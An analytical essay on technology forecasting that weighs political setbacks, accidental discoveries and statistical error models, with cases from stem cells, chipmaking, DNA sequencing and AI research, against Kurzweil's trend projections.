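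Kurzweil's claim that the controversy hastened this work has some support. Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid using embryos, and in 2003 the US government spent almost eight times as much on adult human stem cells as on embryonic ones. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues that the American limits increased stem-cell funding worldwide by prompting states, companies and donors to step in.

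The timing suggests that the American funding limits did not play a large role in the development of reprogramming. Yamanaka worked in Japan and had chosen his goal by about 2000, before Bush announced the limits. Bush did not order the NIH to support alternatives to embryonic cells until June 2007, a year after the mouse result. Moral objections to using embryos probably encouraged work on reprogramming, but the funding limits had little identifiable further effect.

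Reprogramming also depended on embryonic stem-cell research. Yamanaka chose his candidate genes from work on mouse embryonic stem cells, which the limits didn't cover. Thomson looked for genes that were unusually active in human embryonic stem cells, which he could do because his own lines were among those eligible for federal money. Both groups relied on what scientists had learned about growing human embryonic stem cells. If Bush had prohibited all research on those cells, instead of limiting which lines could receive federal money, the human version of reprogramming might have come later.

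### From promises to patients

Parson reports that after 1998, researchers often said a new treatment would be ready in five years. By 2004 they were more likely to say ten or twenty, if they gave a number at all. Project Syndicate's *Don't Block Our Medical Future*, a commentary from the Bush years, still estimated that treatments for Parkinson's disease and diabetes could enter clinics in "five years or so". It named restrictive laws as the main obstacle, ahead of any lack of scientific tools.

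Geron began its stem-cell trial for spinal-cord injuries in October 2010 and ended it a year later to save money. Stem-cell treatments showed convincing results in diabetes and encouraging ones in Parkinson's disease in 2025.

| Condition | Source of the cells | Patients | Result reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes (Vertex) | Embryonic | 12 with a full dose | 10 needed no insulin after a year |
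| Parkinson's disease (BlueRock) | Embryonic | 12 | Safe after 18 months, with signs of better movement at the higher dose |
| Parkinson's disease (Kyoto University) | Induced pluripotent | 7 | No serious side effects; 4 of the 6 assessed for benefit moved better without medication |

The diabetes result is the strongest, because people with type 1 diabetes almost never stop needing insulin by chance. The patients have to take drugs that suppress their immune systems, which limits the treatment to people with severe disease. The evidence that the cells work in Parkinson's is much weaker, because the trials had no untreated group and Parkinson's patients often improve after a sham operation. BlueRock began a larger trial with sham surgery in 2025.

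In early 2026 Japan approved the first two treatments made from induced pluripotent stem cells, one for Parkinson's disease and one for severe heart failure. The first approval was based on the Kyoto trial and the second on results from eight patients. Both approvals are conditional and temporary. Japanese law lets companies sell such a treatment once it appears safe and is likely to work, provided they collect more evidence afterward. The approvals don't yet show that the technology helps patients.

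The five-year promises were therefore wrong by about two decades, while the scientists who were cautious in 2004 were roughly right. In 2009 Greg Fish complained that decades of research had produced no cures. This was fair at the time, though human embryonic cells had been available for only 11 of those years. Reprogramming did not make embryonic cells obsolete, since two of the three treatments in the table use them.

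### Politics, fraud and biology

The diabetes treatment provides the best evidence on what took so long. Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist with two diabetic children, used private funds instead of waiting for federal money. He began making stem-cell lines from donated embryos in 2002 and had 17 by the spring of 2004, which he gave to other scientists. In 2014 his laboratory published a reliable method for turning stem cells into insulin-producing cells. Vertex later bought the company he had founded, treated its first patient in 2021 and reported the one-year results in 2025.

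Melton had cells, money and permission almost from the beginning, but he still needed about 12 years to work out how to turn stem cells into insulin-producing cells. The change happens in stages, and at each one scientists have to supply the right chemical signals at the right time. Parson cites an estimate that as many as 3,000 genes may change their activity at each stage. Manufacturing, safety tests and trials took another 11 years, and funding rules were not responsible for most of that time.

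Other countries provide a second check. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden allowed scientists to make new stem-cell lines throughout this period, and none produced an approved treatment for diabetes or Parkinson's disease in the 2000s. This comparison isn't conclusive, because those countries spent far less than the United States could have. With full American funding, more laboratories would have tried to find Melton's recipe, and one might have found it earlier.

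The delay can be divided roughly by cause. The first strong diabetes result came 27 years after Thomson's announcement, 22 years later than the five-year promises. American politics plausibly accounts for one to three of those years, and for three only if nobody abroad made up for any of the lost work. Fraud set the cloning researchers back perhaps two years but delayed the diabetes and Parkinson's work very little. Nearly all the rest came from the difficulty of the biology, the time that clinical trials take and, in Geron's case, a shortage of money. These delays also overlapped. A laboratory that had no recipe in 2003 would not have treated patients that year even with unlimited federal funding, so removing the political obstacle would have saved less time than it appears to have added.

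Politics had fairly little effect on stem-cell treatments, so the controversies are weak evidence for critics who cite them as proof that politics derails forecasts. Kurzweil was right that scientists would find substitutes, but patients still waited decades because developing a treatment took a very long time even without obstruction. The larger error in the 1998 forecasts was underestimating how much work remained. Accounting for bans and frauds would have corrected them by only a few years.

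## Accidental discoveries: whether they defeat forecasting

A forecaster can list the setbacks that might delay a known technology, such as a ban or a failed trial, and allow some time for them. Accidental discoveries are harder to allow for, because nobody can list them in advance. If progress depends heavily on them, a curve fitted to past progress partly reflects luck, which might not continue.

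### What counts as an accident

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, after a tale about three princes who kept discovering, by accident and good judgment, "things which they were not in quest of". The sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote a history of the word with Elinor Barber, *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity* (2004), thought Walpole's definition was too narrow because it excluded scientists who look for something for years and then stumble on it. Merton's own definition, from 1948, requires an observation that is unanticipated, conflicts with existing theory, and is important enough to start a new one.

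Yaqub developed the best-known classification of accidental discoveries in *Serendipity* (2018), after six months in Merton's archive. He collected 118 examples, dropped eight that did not fit, and sorted the rest by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and what the discovery solved.

| Type | What the researcher wanted | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | To solve a particular problem | That problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulfur touched a hot stove |
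| Walpolian | To solve a particular problem | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard-gas explosion in 1943 found that the soldiers' white blood cell counts had dropped, which led to chemotherapy |
| Bushian | Nothing in particular | An existing problem | Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which came from saccharin |
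| Stephanian | Nothing in particular | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903, saw that the pieces held together, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

Some discoveries are hard to classify. Fahlberg had a broad remit, but a sugar importer paid for his research, so Yaqub admits that it could also count as a search for something useful. A surprising discovery isn't always accidental. Biologists were surprised that Yamanaka needed only four genes to reprogram a cell, but he found them by a systematic search.

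Some of these types are harder to forecast than others. Someone in 1830 could have predicted heat-resistant rubber, because inventors already wanted it, but not when or how it would be made. Nobody in 1902 was predicting safety glass for cars. Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s, so an accident that helped them would resemble Goodyear's. It would upset a forecast of the date much more than a forecast that such machines will eventually exist.

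Yaqub also argues that accidental discoveries are not purely random, because someone needs enough theory to see that a result is odd and enough skill or equipment to notice it. Errors, contaminated samples and colleagues who can explain what went wrong also help. About 500 people watched William Ramsay pass electricity through his newly discovered gases at a lecture in 1912, but only Georges Claude saw that the glow could make a commercial lamp. If Yaqub is right, more laboratories and better instruments should produce more accidental discoveries, which supports Kurzweil's argument.

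### How common accidents are

Sampat and Yaqub call serendipity "a hypothesis, not a fact", because people who cite famous accidents rarely count the discoveries that went to plan. Researchers have since tried to count both, and their results differ widely.

*Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) compared a list of 1,437 approved drugs with stories of chance discovery from three books and a paper. Chance had helped researchers find 84 of the drugs, or 5.8 percent. Another 263 were chemical relatives of those 84, which raised the share to 24.1 percent. Among cancer drugs, the share including relatives was 35.2 percent.

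The larger figures measure how much medicine owes to past accidents, but they are weak evidence of how often accidents happen. For example, the count includes 21 relatives of penicillin that chemists made on purpose. The four sources are also unlikely to be representative, since two of them mention chance or accident in their titles. However, Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues point out that scientists may leave luck out of their published accounts, so the true share could be higher.

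A stricter study found much less luck in the discovery of recent antidepressants. López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025), in *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, checked the original papers on 20 antidepressants introduced since the early 1980s and found no accident in the history of 18. The exceptions were moclobemide, which chemists had made to lower blood fats, and a form of ketamine, an anesthetic whose effect on mood was discovered in people who took it illegally.

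The same researchers had earlier found that chance played a part in the discovery of most psychiatric drugs of the 1950s. One of these was imipramine, a failed treatment for schizophrenia that turned out to relieve depression. That accident led to planned research. Later studies showed that imipramine stops nerve cells from reabsorbing serotonin, and a team at the drug company Eli Lilly set out to find a molecule that did only that. They made 55 compounds and in 1972 picked out fluoxetine, later sold as Prozac.

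The best evidence on patents comes from surveying inventors. *The R&D process in the US and Japan* (Nagaoka and Walsh, 2009) reports a survey that covered 3,658 patents in Japan and 1,919 in the United States, according to RIETI, the Japanese research institute that helped run it. In the United States, half the inventions were the goal of a research project, 12 percent were expected by-products, and about 12 percent were unexpected by-products. The rest arose outside research projects or grew from ideas that did. In Japan, only 3.5 percent were unexpected by-products.

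These numbers are far below the popular claim that half of all patents are happy accidents, which ScienceAlert repeats from a book on invention. That claim comes from a different survey, from 2005. Such a high figure could arise from counting every unplanned invention as an accident. In the American data, about half the inventions were not the intended result of a project, but most of those were not surprises.

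The highest estimate concerns medical research grants. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, examined 90,962 NIH grants and about 1.25 million links between grants and the papers they helped fund. The NIH labels each grant with topics, such as particular diseases. Aslan and colleagues trained a program on those labels, used it to label the papers, and checked whether each paper had a topic that its grant lacked. Seventy percent did, or 58 percent after the researchers merged similar topics.

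A new topic is much weaker evidence of an accident than an inventor's own statement. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, based on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, found that they changed course for several reasons, including failure, curiosity and luck. The program also made mistakes, some of which would look like changes of topic. Only 11 to 13 percent of the papers had no topic in common with their grant.

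| Study | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | 1,437 drugs | Chance helped researchers find the drug | 5.8% |
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | 1,437 drugs | The same, plus chemical relatives | 24.1% |
| López-Muñoz and colleagues | 20 newer antidepressants | Chance at any stage | 10% |
| Nagaoka and Walsh | 1,919 American patents | The inventor did not expect the by-product | About 12% |
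| Nagaoka and Walsh | 3,658 Japanese patents | The inventor did not expect the by-product | 3.5% |
| Aslan and colleagues | 1.25 million grant–paper links | The paper has a topic that the grant lacked | 58–70% |

The studies disagree mostly because they count different things. In those that classify individual drugs or patents, roughly 4 to 12 percent were surprises. That is common enough to matter, but most inventions come from people who were looking for something similar.

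None of these shares measures importance, and a few accidents may matter more than all the others together. Yaqub gives a chain of examples that begins with the chemist William Perkin, who found a synthetic dye while trying to make the malaria drug quinine. Paul Ehrlich later noticed that some dyes stain only bacteria, which suggested that a chemical might kill bacteria and spare the patient. Other chemists then tested dyes as medicines and found the sulfa drugs. If Perkin had missed his dye, several other discoveries might have come later.

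### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper made the most general case against forecasts of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws that make its course predictable, and Marxism was one of his main targets. Herbert Marcuse's 1959 review, *Historical Laws*, summarizes Popper's main argument: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history.

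Few people would dispute the first premise. Popper thought the second was almost self-evident, and *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would no longer be future knowledge.

*Artificial Intelligence Is Back, Or Not* (2014), a technology blog page, argues against Kurzweil that anyone who knows when an innovation will happen knows enough to make it happen today. This goes too far. Mathematicians can't name the next record prime number, but they can safely predict that somebody will find one larger than the largest known, because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes and people keep looking. In 1965, Moore similarly forecast chips that he did not yet know how to design.

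A forecaster can therefore predict a rate without predicting the discoveries behind it, which is Kurzweil's point about molecules in a gas. The blog accepts that Kurzweil's law might show that new technologies will keep arriving faster, and objects mainly to predictions of which ones. Popper ruled out only predictions that depend on how knowledge will grow, and allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, as in economics.

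But predicting a rate works only if there are many discoveries. Suppose useful accidents happen independently at a steady average rate. In a field that averages 100 a year, the yearly number typically varies by about 10 percent, which a forecaster can almost ignore. If a field depends on major accidents that come once a decade on average, a forecaster should expect two in the next 20 years, but there is a 14 percent chance of none and a 32 percent chance of three or more. Chains like Perkin's make the numbers even more variable, because one accident makes others more likely.

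Popper's second argument is more damaging to Kurzweil. He distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. A trend that has persisted for centuries can change within a decade, so a forecaster has to know which conditions sustain it and whether they will last. The argument applies directly to Moore's Law, which depended on rising research spending and silicon's unusual chemistry.

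Popper's argument also applies to the step from computing to intelligence. Price-performance has a known unit, and a forecaster can project it without knowing how engineers will achieve it. But to say how much computation a superhuman machine needs, a forecaster has to know how it would work, which is the kind of future knowledge Popper had in mind. The same objection limits the critics, because anyone who says that the Singularity can't happen this century is predicting what people will fail to discover. The argument supports wide uncertainty about the date but gives no reason to think the date must be late.

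### Whether somebody else would have found it

An accidental discovery disrupts a forecast less if someone else would soon have made it anyway. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people, including calculus and the telephone. They concluded that these depended more on the state of knowledge at the time than on any one person. Merton and Barber later studied 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with three to nine. In 1961, Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions arose because a scientist stopped working on a problem after hearing that a rival had solved it.

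Some accidental discoveries follow earlier observations or predictions. Penicillin is probably the most famous accidental discovery in medicine, and it began when Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a stray mold had killed bacteria in a dish. According to *The virtue of innovation*, two other scientists had seen molds act against bacteria 58 years earlier, and a book that had just appeared contained a 60-page section on how one microbe can inhibit another. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found radiation left over from the early universe while trying to get rid of noise in an antenna. The physicist George Gamow had predicted this radiation two decades earlier, but they did not know about his prediction.

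These examples also show that a missed discovery can take a long time to be picked up again. The early observations of mold led to no medicine for decades, and more than ten years passed after Fleming's observation before Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues developed a way of producing the drug. A 20-year forecast therefore can't rely only on the assumption that someone would eventually have made the discovery, because it might have come too late.

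A list of multiple discoveries also can't show how many discoveries only one person would have made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a way to estimate this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In his model, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three in 61, which is close to Merton's 179 and 51. But only one person reaches for each of 368 apples, and nobody reaches for another 368. If we remove one person, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody reaches for that person's apple.

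Price chose the number of apples to match Merton's data, so the agreement is weak support for the model. His example does show that multiple discoveries can be common even when a large share of discoveries would not have happened on time without a particular person. The discoveries grouped together on these lists also may not really have been the same. Yaqub cites the sociologist Susan Cozzens, who argues that scientists partly create multiples afterward, when they settle disputes over who was first.

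Independent discovery is most likely where many people work on the same problem with similar tools. Chipmaking and present-day AI fit that description quite well, but a chemist's accidental discovery in 1903, made after dropping a flask, does not.

### The accident before Moore's Law

One of the most important accidents in chip history happened at Bell Labs in 1955. Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick were heating silicon wafers in a furnace so that small amounts of other elements would soak into the surface and change how it conducted electricity. The heat kept damaging the wafers. One day the hydrogen flowing through the furnace accidentally caught fire and produced water vapor, which reacted with the silicon to form a thin layer of glassy oxide. The surface under the oxide was undamaged.

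Frosch and Derick then found that the oxide blocked some of the elements they were adding. If they etched a hole in it, those elements entered the silicon only through the hole. This technique, called oxide masking, let engineers choose where to build each part of a transistor. In 1959 Jean Hoerni at Fairchild used it in a process for making flat transistors, and his colleague Robert Noyce used that process to design an integrated circuit. Germanium, the material in most transistors of the time, has an oxide that dissolves in water, so engineers couldn't easily use it as a mask in the same way.

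The accident fits two of Yaqub's types. It solved the problem Frosch and Derick were working on, and it later helped solve one they had not been considering, how to put many components on one chip.

Moore's 1965 graph began in 1959, so his data contain no jump from this discovery. The accident helped create the trend before anyone started to measure it. Kurzweil's longer chart covers 1955 and shows price-performance doubling about every two years from 1950 to 1966 without an obvious break. This supports his view that a smooth curve can include large accidents. The evidence would be stronger if we knew what the curve would have looked like without oxide masking. Several other laboratories were heating silicon in furnaces, so one of them might well have made the same discovery within a few years, though this is a guess.

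### Trends that break upward

The cost of DNA sequencing fell much faster after 2007 than its earlier trend suggested. The National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007. The cost halved every 19 or 20 months over that period, close to the rate Kurzweil had found for the years up to 2004. It then fell more than 900-fold in four years, to about $7,700 in October 2011, halving roughly every five months.

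Anyone who had extended the earlier trend from 2007 would have expected sequencing a genome to cost about $1.3 million in 2011, nearly 170 times the actual cost. In 2005 Kurzweil had said he could predict the cost of sequencing in 2012. Progress was rapid, as he had claimed in general terms, but it did not follow the rate he relied on.

The cause was a new generation of machines that read millions of short pieces of DNA at once. Their development was mostly planned, and the NIH had been funding work toward a $1,000 genome since 2004. But one of the main methods began by chance. In 1997, the Cambridge chemists Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman were using fluorescent labels to watch an enzyme copy DNA when they realized that the same technique could read the sequence.

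From 2011 to 2022 the cost fell more slowly, halving every two years and nine months to reach about $500. A forecaster who extended the steep trend in 2011 would have made a much larger error than one who extended the slower trend in 2007.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years earlier the new value arrived than the past trend predicted. For example, if a quantity was 600 five years ago and was growing by two units a year, a new value of 800 would be 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. The investigation called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value departed from it.

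The researchers found 88 jumps across 38 trends, each equal to at least ten years of progress, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology as a whole.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the ten events, which include an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, and the first intercontinental missiles. AI Impacts did not sort them by whether luck was involved, but nearly all were large projects whose builders knew what they wanted. In 1987 physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, when the accepted theory had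 seemed to rule out anything much above 30. The discovery was a great surprise, but they had been looking for such materials.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest example of a jump that began with an accident. In 1938, chemists in Berlin were checking whether uranium turned into radium when they discovered that uranium atoms can split. But the jump in explosive power came seven years later, after the US government had spent about $23 billion in today's terms on building a bomb. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years' worth of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, the only disease for which AI Impacts checked its effect. Accidental discoveries and jumps therefore mostly don't coincide. An accidental discovery usually needs years of development, which spreads its effect over many points on the curve.

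Some jumps were even predictable. Grace points out that aircraft had been faster than ships for years but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Anyone who tracked both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

The measure also makes jumps hard to find in fast-moving fields. If a quantity doubles every two years, a ten-year jump requires a sudden 32-fold improvement, and a hundred-year jump requires one of about 10^15. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or from AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-recognition contest in 2012. Unexpected advances may still have happened in those fields, but even a large one equaled only a few years of normal progress, which makes long-range forecasts of such fields safer.

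### Accidents and surprises in AI

AI researchers have made accidental discoveries too. At OpenAI, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards were training small neural networks to do arithmetic, and at first the networks only memorized the examples. According to a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review*, they accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. By then, some of the networks had learned to solve problems that weren't in their training examples.

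Power, Burda and colleagues described the effect in *Grokking* (2022). In one test, a network learned to divide whole numbers in a system where counting starts again at zero after 96. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on new examples until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Researchers had generally assumed that more training would not help a network that had only memorized its examples. They have learned a lot from grokking about how networks learn, but it has had no obvious effect on the pace of AI progress.

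An earlier surprise probably mattered more. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever, also at OpenAI, trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character of text. They found that a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had trained it to. This encouraged OpenAI to train larger models on more varied text, and its first GPT model followed in 2018. By then two other groups, at the Allen Institute for AI and the teaching organization fast.ai, had also shown that training on plain text helps with other language tasks. If Radford and his colleagues had missed that unit, it would probably have delayed the field by months rather than decades.

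The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 was a bigger surprise than either, but it was not accidental. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations. Computer scientists had found methods faster than trying them all, but the time these took still grew exponentially with n. The hypothesis was that this is true of every possible method. Researchers had used it since about 2000 to argue that many other problems were hard.

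On October 26, OpenAI released the refutation its AI had found, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models had found the core of such an algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release.

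People had been looking for faster ways to solve 3-SAT for decades, so this discovery doesn't meet Walpole's definition or even Merton's broader one. A deliberate search solved the intended problem, and the surprise was that a solution existed. It also looks like a multiple discovery, since two companies with similar tools found such algorithms, and Anthropic's model had the core of its own algorithm before OpenAI published. AI systems were improving so quickly at mathematics that forecasters could have expected them to settle some famous open questions at about this time, though many experts would still have guessed wrong about the answer to this one.

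## How wide the error becomes when shocks are counted

A forecaster can account for setbacks and lucky finds by measuring how much such events have disturbed past trends, then using that to estimate the likely error of a new forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* with the costs of dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer. Their method doesn't require knowing what caused each shock, so it treats a recession and an accidental discovery the same way.

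### A random walk with drift

Forecasters usually fit Moore's Law by drawing the straight line closest to the data on a logarithmic chart. This treats every shock as temporary. If a factory fire pushes the price of memory chips 20 percent above the trend this year, the forecaster still expects next year's price to be back on the line.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead. In this model a quantity has a steady average growth rate plus a random shock each year, and the shocks accumulate:

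yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is the year's shock, which comes from a bell curve with standard deviation K. After the fire, the price falls at the usual rate from its new, higher level, so it returns to the old trend only if later shocks happen to lower it. Farmer and Lafond found that this model gave more accurate forecasts on average than the fitted line, especially over short periods.

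The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average rate of change over the past m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs, because the ups and downs in between cancel out. If the data start in an unusually expensive year, the estimated trend will be too steep.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings a new shock with variance K², so over a forecast distance of τ years the shocks add K²τ. The estimated rate is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that by τ². If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is therefore

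K²(τ + τ²/m).

Suppose, for example, that price-performance doubles every two years, so its natural logarithm rises by 0.347 a year. Let K be 0.2, which means that a typical year's progress is about 20 percent above or below the average. With 40 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 10), or 1.2, and the standard error is its square root, about 1.1. Dividing by 0.347 converts this to about 3.2 years of progress. The central forecast is a 1,024-fold improvement, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the result will fall between 340-fold and 3,100-fold.

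If K is 0.5, the standard error grows to about 7.9 years, and the same two-thirds range runs from 66-fold to nearly 16,000-fold. The forecaster must also estimate K from the data, which adds about another 3 percent to the standard error when the data cover 40 years.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Most of Farmer and Lafond's data came from a Santa Fe Institute collection, whose compilers took whatever cost records they could find. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Only four are electronic hardware, and these improved much faster than most of the others.

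Farmer and Lafond then tested their forecasting method on past data. For each technology and each starting year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. Many overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicted, but their average square was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to correlation between one year's shock and the next. In their revised model, a fraction θ of each shock carries over into the following year. The model fit best with θ = 0.63, so a shock that raises costs by 10 percent in one year raises them by roughly another 6 percent in the next.

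For forecasts far into the future, this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9, and the standard error by nearly 1.4. The table applies the formulas to the illustrative technology above, again with 40 years of data, and gives the errors in years of progress.

| Forecast distance | K = 0.2, independent shocks | K = 0.2, correlated shocks | K = 0.5, independent shocks | K = 0.5, correlated shocks |
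|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 20 years | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 10.7 |
| 40 years | 5.2 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 17.6 |

Farmer and Lafond chose the value of 0.63 to fit the errors, so it is less certain than it looks. When they estimated the correlation directly from each technology's record, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The higher value may partly make up for something the model lacks, such as changes in the average rate of progress.

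Technologies also tended to improve slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts made further ahead. The evidence for this was weak up to 11 years ahead and stronger beyond that, though few of the records are long enough to test it well.

The measured shocks are large even in computing. K was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips. The natural logarithm of a transistor's cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, so a typical shock equalled about half a year of progress. These costs vary far too much to fit Kurzweil's (2010) description, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, of the growth of price-performance over 110 years as "perfectly smooth". Some of the variation reflects gluts and shortages of chips, but K would still be close to zero if the gas analogy held exactly.

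Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that doubles every two years would therefore have a K of about 0.28. With correlated shocks, a 20-year forecast for it would have a standard error of about six years. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern, but they suggested that investors may be trading higher risk for higher returns, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

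The technologies that improve fastest also recover from setbacks soonest, which helps Kurzweil's case. A six-year error is serious, but it would not move a forecast from 2045 to 2100.

### Technologies missing from the data

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the database's original 66 technologies because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 include crude oil, gasoline, corn, refined sugar and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear power rose by about 14 percent a year over the 20 years of data.

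This makes sense if the aim is to study technologies that improve, but it uses hindsight. Farmer and Lafond tested each forecast using only earlier data, yet they used each technology's full history to decide whether to include it. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known that nuclear power would end up among the 13. Experts didn't know either, since they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond checked that removing a random half of the 53 technologies made little difference, but that can't show what would happen if the 13 were put back.

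A more serious gap is that a technology has no price history until it reaches the market. Fusion power, for example, can't appear in a database of costs, however long researchers have worked on it. The measured value of K therefore reflects only the ups and downs of technologies that succeeded. It can't be used to estimate the chance that a new one will fail completely, and that chance matters a great deal for predictions about nanorobots or brain uploading.

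Selection bias can mislead pessimists too. *Metric selection bias*, a LessWrong essay, objects to economists who treat the slowdown in Moore's Law as evidence that technology in general is stagnating. They chose Moore's Law because it had been exceptionally successful, and a trend chosen for that reason is more likely to weaken later than one chosen at random.

### Lasting breaks in a trend

The formula assumes that the average growth rate never changes. If the doubling time lengthens permanently from two years to four, the technology is five years behind the forecast after ten years and 15 years behind after 30. Independent shocks, by contrast, tend to cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the length of the forecast.

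Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks like this, but their data contain several, which made the measured errors larger. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is reasonable for forecasts of 20 years, but Kurzweil's 2005 book looks 40 years ahead, to 2045, and there is far less evidence about forecasts of that length.

Processor clock speeds show how badly the formula can fail for a single technology. Extending their pre-2005 trend to 2024 gives a figure about a hundred times too high. Even allowing for correlated shocks of the size typical for a technology improving that fast, the forecast is off by nearly three standard errors. Under the model, the chance of a miss at least that large is less than one in a hundred. The formula missed by even more in the other direction when DNA sequencing costs fell suddenly after 2007. These are two of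 the most famous breaks in any technology, so they don't prove that the formula is usually wrong. But they suggest that a forecaster should ask engineers what is sustaining a trend, since many of them knew by 2004 that chips were getting too hot.

### From hardware to intelligence

The formula covers only the cost of a technology. A date for matching the human brain also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power, which has its own error.

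Independent errors combine by adding their squares. If the standard error of the brain estimate is a factor of 100 and price-performance doubles every two years, that error equals 13.3 years of progress. The hardware forecast, with K at 0.2 and correlated shocks, has a standard error of 4.3 years. The combined error is the square root of 13.3² + 4.3², or 14.0 years, so removing every shock from the hardware trend would reduce it by less than a year.

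By emphasizing setbacks and accidents, the critics therefore miss the largest source of error in this part of Kurzweil's forecast, which is uncertainty about how much computation intelligence needs. We could learn very little about that from even a perfect record of past shocks in chipmaking. The calculation also leaves out the time developers need to write the software, for which there is no comparable cost record.

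### Later tests of trend forecasts

Forecasts might improve if they used production as well as time. Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who described it in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) tested such forecasts on 51 products and technologies and found that their method of estimating the errors worked reasonably well.

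Adding production data did little to protect forecasts against shocks. Lafond and colleagues found that when a forecast based on time was too high, one based on production was usually too high by a similar amount. The two methods give similar forecasts because production often grows exponentially, so total output doubles at fairly regular intervals.

Later solar panel prices provide a test of Farmer and Lafond's forecast. In 2013 a panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, and they expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year. They gave a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast works out at about 27 cents for 2024, with a 95 percent range reaching down to about 6 cents. By late 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents, or between 7 and 8 cents in 2013 money. The central forecast was much too high, but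 the price was inside the range.

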